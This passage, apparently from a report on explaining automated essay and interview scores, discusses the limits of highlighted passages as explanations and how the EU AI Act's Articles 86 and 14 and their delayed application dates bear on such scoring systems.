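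Evidence against a score is probably most useful when it is short, unlike the long debate display in the fact-checking experiments. For the osmosis answer, a single line beside S4 would be enough, such as "These terms do not state what osmosis leads to." The system would first have to detect the problem, and if it could do so reliably, the developers could use that detection to correct the score.

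Readers may take the highlighted sentences for a complete account of the score. A simple line for each point without a passage, such as "Consequence: none found" or "Organisation: judged on the whole essay", could prevent this.

### Whether a highlight would satisfy the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes additional duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many of the uses listed in its Annex III. The list covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, decide admission to education, filter job applications or evaluate job candidates. It also covers systems that evaluate workers' performance, which could include software that scores a teacher's lessons.

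Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of these systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A practice essay would rarely qualify, but an exam that determines university admission or an interview score that leads to a rejection might.

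The organisation using the system must then explain clearly and meaningfully what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article doesn't mention highlights, and a highlight alone would probably not be enough. A candidate can't tell from a highlight whether the software made the decision or only advised someone, or whether anyone checked the score. If a second model chose the passage, presenting that passage as the basis for the score would also misdescribe the system's role.

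Highlights are less useful when people have lost something, which is usually when they ask for explanations. A student who wrongly received 4 points for the osmosis answer has no reason to complain, but one who correctly received 3 may want to know why the fourth is missing, and there is no passage to highlight for a missing point. A short written explanation would be better. It could state that software proposed 3 points, an examiner checked and confirmed them, and neither found a consequence in the answer. Highlights on S1 and S3 could then show where the student earned the 3 points.

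In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that explanations should cover the data used, how the system used them and how it reached the result. It says people need enough information to recognise a violation of their rights and make a complaint. BEUC is a campaigning organisation, but it bases its position partly on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

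In that case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an algorithm had rated a woman's creditworthiness as too low for a phone contract. The court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. The court was interpreting the GDPR, so its ruling doesn't settle what Article 86 requires. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, so Article 86 may matter most when a person uses an automated score to make the final decision.

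Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. A highlight can help with this, but the article doesn't require one. If reviewers take an exact quotation as proof that the score is right, the highlight works against the purpose of Article 14, even if they can change the score.

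### When the duties apply

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Annex III systems include those used in employment and education, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For these systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including Article 14 on human oversight, now apply from 2 December 2027.

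It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in Chapter IX, and the amended list of dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't give it a separate date. Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), said the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the amendment kept the general date for provisions without their own dates. On that reading, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, don't apply until December 2027. The amendment doesn't specify how the right works in the meantime.

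Existing scorers may be exempt from these duties for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act generally applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86 as well as Article 14, so a private employer could keep using an unchanged interview scorer without being subject to either duty. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which could include a state examination board, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.
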